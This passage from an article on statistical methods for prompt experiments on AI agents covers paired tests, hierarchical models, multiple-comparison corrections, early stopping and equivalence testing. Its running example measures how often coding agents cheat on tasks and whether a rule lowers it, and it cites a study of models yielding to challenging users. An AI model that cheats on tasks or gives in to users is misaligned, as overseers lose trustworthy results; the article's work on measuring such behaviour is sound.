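Scenarios A and B account for the whole fall, and another sample of six might include neither. The t-test's 95% interval runs from a 14-point rise to a 54-point fall.

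The fall is real for these six scenarios taken together (p = 0.02 with scenarios held fixed), but it is a mistake to present it as a result about the whole pool of scenarios.

Errors of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. At those extremes, a test at the 5% level has a false positive rate of 24% and 43%, respectively. A useful check, described in the same paper, is to compare two samples from the same model, where the true effect is zero. In a prompt experiment, the researcher can run the control prompt in both arms and see whether the planned analysis finds a difference.

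### From paired differences to hierarchical models

The paired t-test on one difference per scenario assumes that the scenarios are independent draws and that the differences are roughly normal. Normality matters less as the number of scenarios grows. With few scenarios, the test is still valid if the differences are close to normal, but its confidence intervals are wide.

The permutation test doesn't assume normality. If the rule has no effect, each scenario's difference could equally well have had the opposite sign, so the test computes the total for every combination of signs and counts how many totals are at least as far from zero as the observed one. In the example, four differences are nonzero, and 6 of the 16 combinations meet that condition, so p = 0.375. With five scenarios, the permutation test cannot reach 0.05, just as McNemar's test cannot with five discordant pairs.

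Clustered standard errors keep the individual runs in the analysis and are most useful when scenarios have different numbers of runs, or when several scenarios share a repository. Miller gives a version for paired differences:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over scenarios of (sum of that scenario's deviations from the average difference)² ),

where n is the total number of paired differences. If J scenarios have equal numbers of runs, this equals the standard error from the paired t-test multiplied by √((J − 1)/J). It is therefore slightly too small, and researchers often make matters worse by combining it with the normal threshold of 1.96. Even with perfectly normal differences, the false positive rate is then about 10% with ten scenarios and 15% with five. Using the t distribution and undoing the factor solves the problem, but in this simple design that just reproduces the paired t-test.

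A mixed-effects logistic regression, the kind of model McMillan simulated, can handle unequal numbers of runs, several wordings and several models in one analysis. To support a claim about new scenarios, the regression needs random terms for both the base rate and the prompt effect. NIST's AI 800-3, as quoted by Future Ethics, calls this family of models "one promising approach".

The extra flexibility requires more assumptions, mainly that the random terms follow normal distributions on the log-odds scale. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that a simple mixed model also assumes the same variance within every group, whereas clustered standard errors use the variation observed in each group. It suggests running both and comparing the results.

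With few scenarios, the mixed model often estimates the variance of the prompt effect as exactly zero by chance. It then assumes that the prompt works equally well in every scenario, which reproduces the false finding from the first table.

A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same structure but adds a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, including the variances. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents such a framework, developed at the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with nested data and expensive runs. The software, also called HiBayES, works on logs from Inspect, a tool for running AI evaluations, and its documentation recommends exploring the data and the candidate models first.

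These models also improve the estimates for individual scenarios by pulling extreme ones towards the average. In the example, random variation between runs accounts for about 45% of the variance between the six differences. A simple calculation that treats the variances as known therefore moves each estimate 45% of the way to the average fall of 20 points. The fall of 70 points in scenario A becomes 48, and the rise of 10 in scenario D becomes a fall of 3.

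With few scenarios, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a simplified model with normal differences uses a half-normal prior for the standard deviation of the effect. The probability that the rule lowers cheating on average is about 98% if the prior's scale is 10 points and 93% if it is 30 points. Six scenarios are too few to show which prior is better, so the researcher has to justify the choice beforehand and report the result under both.

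For an experiment with one model, one wording and equal numbers of runs, the paired t-test is a good main analysis because anyone can check it by hand. The fuller models are worth the extra work when the design crosses several factors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces the evalstats software, uses non-Bayesian methods but argues that having no measure of uncertainty is a far greater risk than choosing the wrong school of statistics.

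### Many comparisons

A researcher who tests twenty useless rules at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one significant result, if the tests are independent. Holm's correction keeps that chance at 5% or below.

1. Sort the k p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Only the results before it are significant.

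For the seven agents in the main BAITBENCH study, the first threshold is 0.0071, and GPT-5.4's p-value of less than 0.001 is below it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's p-value of 0.011 exceeds the second threshold of 0.0083, so the procedure stops with one significant effect.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* applied the correction to twelve tests of efficiency. When Claude looked up repository notes only as needed, it wrote fewer tokens to its cache in all 11 tasks compared (p = 0.001). Multiplying by 12 gives a corrected p-value of 0.012, which is still significant. The other efficiency measures showed no significant difference after correction.

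The correction works only if k includes every comparison the researcher made. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, therefore corrects across all pairs of models by default, rather than only the interesting ones. It also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This is a sensible choice for screening many candidate prompts before a second experiment.

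### Why the best of many prompts disappoints

Researchers usually reword a prompt several times before settling on a version, so the final result benefits from luck. In a demonstration for *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), a researcher reworded a planning prompt until GPT-4.1 solved 8 of 10 tasks, then reworded it to lower the score until GPT-4.1 solved 3 of 10. A reader who sees only one of the prompts can't tell how much rewording went into it.

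Chance alone could produce a gap like this. If 20 wordings each had a true success rate of 50% and were each tested on ten equally hard tasks, the best would solve 79% of the tasks on average and the worst 21%. The demonstration doesn't give the number of wordings tried, so readers can't tell how much of the gap was real.

The same thing happens with rules against cheating. Suppose a researcher tests 20 wordings that have no effect, with 50 runs each, and the agent cheats in 50% of runs. The best wording will appear to lower cheating by about 13 percentage points. To avoid this error, the researcher can choose the wording on one set of scenarios and measure its effect on another, with fresh runs in both arms.

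Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, tested this remedy on 80 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They compared a basic agent with two more elaborate workflows, one that added planning and a verifier and one that asked for approval before irreversible actions. Each workflow attempted each task twice, for 480 runs per model. They used 40 tasks to choose the best workflow and to look for types of task where its advantage shrank, then repeated the comparison on the other 40 without changing those choices.

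With Qwen3-8B, the workflow with planning and a verifier beat the basic agent by 3.75 points on the first half, or three more successes in 80 runs. On the second half the difference was zero. With Qwen2.5-7B, the approval workflow scored best on the first half and led by 2.5 points on the second, which was too little to confirm a benefit. Each model had ten planned claims, and the second half confirmed none of them.

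Xu and colleagues withheld judgement on 14 of the 20 claims before any significance test, because the rules the method found were not stable enough. The method searches for a rule, based on features such as goal length or the tools required, that gives more weight to the tasks where the advantage weakens. It then repeats the search on resampled data to see whether it finds a similar rule. The highest stability score was 0.37 for one model and 0.27 for the other, well below the 0.60 they had required in advance.

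These results don't show that the workflows are equally good. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that 40 tasks give little power, and splitting the data made the confirmation sample that small. In a simulation with a real weakness built in and 200 tasks for confirmation, the whole procedure found the weakness 65% of the time. A team that wants to search and confirm needs enough tasks for both halves.

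### How low power exaggerates effects

Selection also occurs when researchers publish only significant results. Suppose a rule lowers cheating from 50% to 40%, and an experiment tests it with 61 independent runs per arm. The standard error is 9.0 points, so the estimated reduction has to exceed 17.6 points to be significant, which happens in 20% of experiments. The significant estimates average about 23 points, 2.3 times the true effect.

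*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this a magnitude error, or Type M error. A sign error, or Type S error, is a significant result in the wrong direction. In this example, only about 1 in 200 significant results has the wrong sign. If the rule lowered cheating by only 2 points, the same experiment would have 5.6% power. About a quarter of its significant results would then have the wrong sign, and the average exaggeration would be more than tenfold.

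Exaggerated results also lead teams to run replications that are too small. A team that believes the published fall of 23 points will calculate that 66 runs per arm are enough for 80% power. That sample gives only 21% power to detect the true effect of 10 points, so the replication will probably fail.

Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating Type S (sign) and Type M (magnitude) errors after a study as well as before it. The calculation needs the study's standard error and a plausible effect size from outside the data, such as the effects of similar rules on other agents. Using the study's own estimate would assume that the estimate isn't exaggerated.

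*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these calculations help neither to design a study nor to interpret its results, and recommends testing against a minimum effect of interest instead of zero. That is often the better test when deciding whether to deploy a prompt. If only a fall of more than 5 points matters, the researcher can check whether the whole interval for the fall lies above 5. But if only significant results are published, the published effects will still be exaggerated, because an estimate must be even larger to pass the stricter test. A reader who sees a large effect from a small experiment still has reason to expect a smaller one if the experiment is repeated.

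### Stopping early

Agent runs are expensive, so researchers are tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once they are significant. Each check is another opportunity for p to fall below 0.05 by chance. When there is no true effect, the false positive rate is 8% with two equally spaced checks, 14% with five, and 25% with twenty.

The simplest solution is to plan a few checks and divide the 5% false-positive rate among them. With five checks, the researcher stops early only if p is below 0.01. Standard group-sequential methods give the same protection with slightly less strict thresholds.

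Confidence sequences allow a check after every run. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability, so the researcher may stop at any point for any reason. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses them to evaluate game-playing agents, because ordinary intervals give no such guarantee. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction for averages of outcomes between 0 and 1. After n runs, the interval is the observed rate plus or minus

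√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²).

The values of δₙ add up to 0.05 over all possible n, which is why the guarantee covers every check. It also makes the interval wider. After 400 runs, the interval is the observed rate ± 14 points, compared with ± 5 points for an ordinary interval at a rate of 50%. There are narrower intervals with the same guarantee, but a team that can limit itself to a few planned checks will usually need fewer runs.

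### The third verdict

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a framework for testing whether an agent has become worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. Ordinary software tests pass or fail, but this framework adds a third verdict, inconclusive. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate lies at or above a required rate, and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive and the agent needs more runs. For example, if the required rate is 85% and an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

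The framework puts the cost of a fixed-size test at about 100 runs per scenario, to detect a drop from 90% to 80% with 90% power. The formula printed for this figure actually gives 190, because it contains a factor of 2 that belongs to a comparison of two versions. A one-sided test of one agent against a fixed standard of 90% does need about 100:

n = ( 1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.28 × √(0.8 × 0.2) )² / 0.1² ≈ 101.

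The paper's worked example gives 109 runs, which matches a similar one-sided formula with the variance calculated at 85%. Neither sample size applies to a prompt experiment, which compares two arms. Bhardwaj's separate formula for comparing two versions gives about 215 runs per version.

Even 215 runs would not give the stated 90% power under the framework's rule for comparing versions. A drop counts as a failure only if it is statistically significant and at least 10 points in the observed data. If the true drop is exactly 10 points, the observed drop will be smaller than that about half the time, so the power is about 50%.

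To reduce the number of runs needed, Bhardwaj uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It keeps a running score of how much better one hypothesis explains the results than the other. In the example, the score starts at zero, falls by about 0.12 after each success and rises by about 0.69 after each failure. The agent passes if the score reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89, so it can pass after 20 straight successes or fail after five straight failures.

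The paper reports an average of 34 runs if the agent has dropped to 80%, but its formula gives 54. The reduction from 101 runs is therefore about half, not two thirds. To compare two prompts, the researcher can apply the same test to the discordant pairs, with the null hypothesis that both directions are equally likely. The pairs must be independent, so each should come from a different scenario if the claim is about new scenarios.

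### Testing for the absence of an effect

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect. They may also be compatible with a large effect, as in the made-up dataset, where the interval includes a fall of 54 points. To show that an effect is too small to matter, the researcher needs an equivalence test.

1. Fix a margin before seeing the data. It should be the largest effect, in either direction, that would make no difference to the decision.
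2. Estimate the effect and its standard error, using the scenario as the unit.
3. Test whether the effect is above the lower margin, then whether it is below the upper margin, each at the 5% level.
4. Declare equivalence only if both tests are significant.

Running two one-sided tests (TOST) gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the equivalence margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided at the 5% level. Suppose 60 scenarios give an estimated fall of 1 point with a standard error of 3.4. The 90% interval runs from a rise of 4.7 points to a fall of 6.7, so the experiment establishes equivalence within 10 points but not within 5.

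*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) points out that an average effect of zero can hide effects that cancel out. In the made-up example, a large enough experiment would show that the rule is equivalent to no rule on average, though it makes a large difference on some tasks.

Khatri's study of context files shows how hard it is to establish a null. Khatri averaged the three runs of each task under each condition, which left 15 differences for Claude and 17 for Codex. A permutation test across the three conditions gave p = 1.00 for Claude and 0.66 for Codex. To test for equivalence, Khatri used 95% intervals, which are stricter than necessary. All the differences between conditions stayed within 10 points for Claude and 15 for Codex.

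The paper reports no margin set in advance, so these are the smallest margins the data satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds and distinguishes them from equivalence. Khatri likewise calls the test descriptive, not "a powered equivalence claim".

An interval that fits inside ±10 points implies a standard error of at most 5.1 points and a minimum detectable effect of at most 14, but in Khatri's simulation the minimum detectable effect is above 30. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the estimates being close to zero, but the width of an interval doesn't depend on where its centre lies. The intervals are more likely narrow because there were many tasks that an agent always passed or always failed, whatever the condition, and resampling differences that are mostly zero produces little variation.

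Such intervals are too narrow to apply to new tasks. If context files decided the outcome in 18% of all tasks, a random sample of 15 would have a 5% chance of containing no such tasks. The average effect could then be 18 points, which is outside the bound of 10. The results on four tasks that Codex sometimes solved are also inconclusive. Codex passed 58% of its runs on these tasks without the file and 42% in each of the other conditions, but with four tasks, a permutation test of two conditions can't give a p-value below 0.125.

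Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri also concludes that more runs per task barely help, but in the paper's own simulation, going from three to ten raised the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

Two other studies illustrate a failed and a successful equivalence test. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) tested a margin of 10 points on 40 tasks. Its estimates under two ways of filling in missing data were −10.0 and −9.6 points, giving equivalence p-values of 0.50 and 0.47. An estimate on the margin always gives a p-value of about 0.5. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of whether models give in to users who challenge them, used 196 questions and confirmed one null within a preset margin of 4.5 points (p = 0.04). It leaves another result, with a bound of 15.2 points, unresolved.

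### The price of a narrow margin

If the true effect is exactly zero, the number of scenarios for 80% power is

J = 8.56 × (τ² + 2σ²/m) / margin²,

where τ² is the variance of the effect across scenarios, σ² the run-to-run variance and m the number of runs per scenario in each arm. The constant is the square of 1.645 + 1.28. This is only 9% more than detecting an effect as large as the margin would take, but margins are usually much smaller than the effects researchers hope to find. With an effect that varies by 20 points, a run-to-run variance of 0.15 and ten runs per arm, a margin of 10 points takes 60 scenarios and a margin of 5 takes 240.

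In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) estimate the power of an experiment they have proposed but not run. The experiment would pause an agent mid-task, change the record of what it has done, and let it continue. The main part would have 288 such pauses across 144 tasks, with three runs per arm at each pause. After allowing for correlation within tasks, they count this as 400 to 550 effective pairs. The standard error would be 3.0 to 3.5 points, so the design could detect a difference of 8 to 10 points.

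Pakhomov and Nijkamp predict in some of their hypotheses that two versions of the record will have the same effect, within a margin of 5 points. They calculate that testing this would take about 1,500 effective pairs, roughly three times as many as they have. They acknowledge that their design can test the direction of its main effects but not equivalence. In an earlier draft they gave a detectable difference of 4 to 5 points, but they withdrew that claim because it didn't follow from their formula.

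Even 1,500 pairs, the number needed to detect a 5-point difference, is slightly too few for an equivalence test. It gives the test about 73% power when both true rates are 50%. Reaching 80% takes about 1,700 pairs, or about 3,400 if the true difference is 2 points, which is still inside the margin. A team that expects to conclude "this prompt makes no difference" should therefore plan its sample size for an equivalence test.

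### Questions for a published claim

A reader can judge most claims about prompts with a few questions, provided the report contains the figures that answer them.

| Question | What the report must contain |
|---|---|
| How many independent scenarios are there? | Numbers of scenarios, source repositories or templates, runs per scenario in each arm, and candidates discarded in screening |
| How common is the behaviour without the prompt? | Counts and rates in both arms |
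| Does the analysis match the claim? | The unit of analysis, the statistical model, and the effect with its 95% interval |
| What could the experiment have detected? | The minimum detectable effect and the smallest effect that matters, with the date on which the researchers fixed it |
| How much did the researchers choose after seeing data? | Every wording tried, every comparison made, and which of them the registered plan included |
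| Why did the runs stop when they did? | The planned number of runs, the number of checks and the stopping rule |
| Does "no effect" rest on an equivalence test? | The margin, the reason for it and the 90% interval |
| Could scoring or missing runs explain the result? | The scorer's error rates and the numbers of failed, refused and repeated runs, for each arm |
| Which agent does the claim cover? | The dated model version, the scaffold, the dates of the runs and the full prompts |

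For model comparisons, Miller also recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores. Other teams can use the correlation to plan their own paired experiments.

If a report has room for only one table, that table should list the number of runs and violations for each scenario in each arm. Six such rows were enough to recalculate every p-value for the made-up dataset, including the three that contradict its headline result. If an experiment has hundreds of scenarios, the table can go in a small file published alongside the paper.
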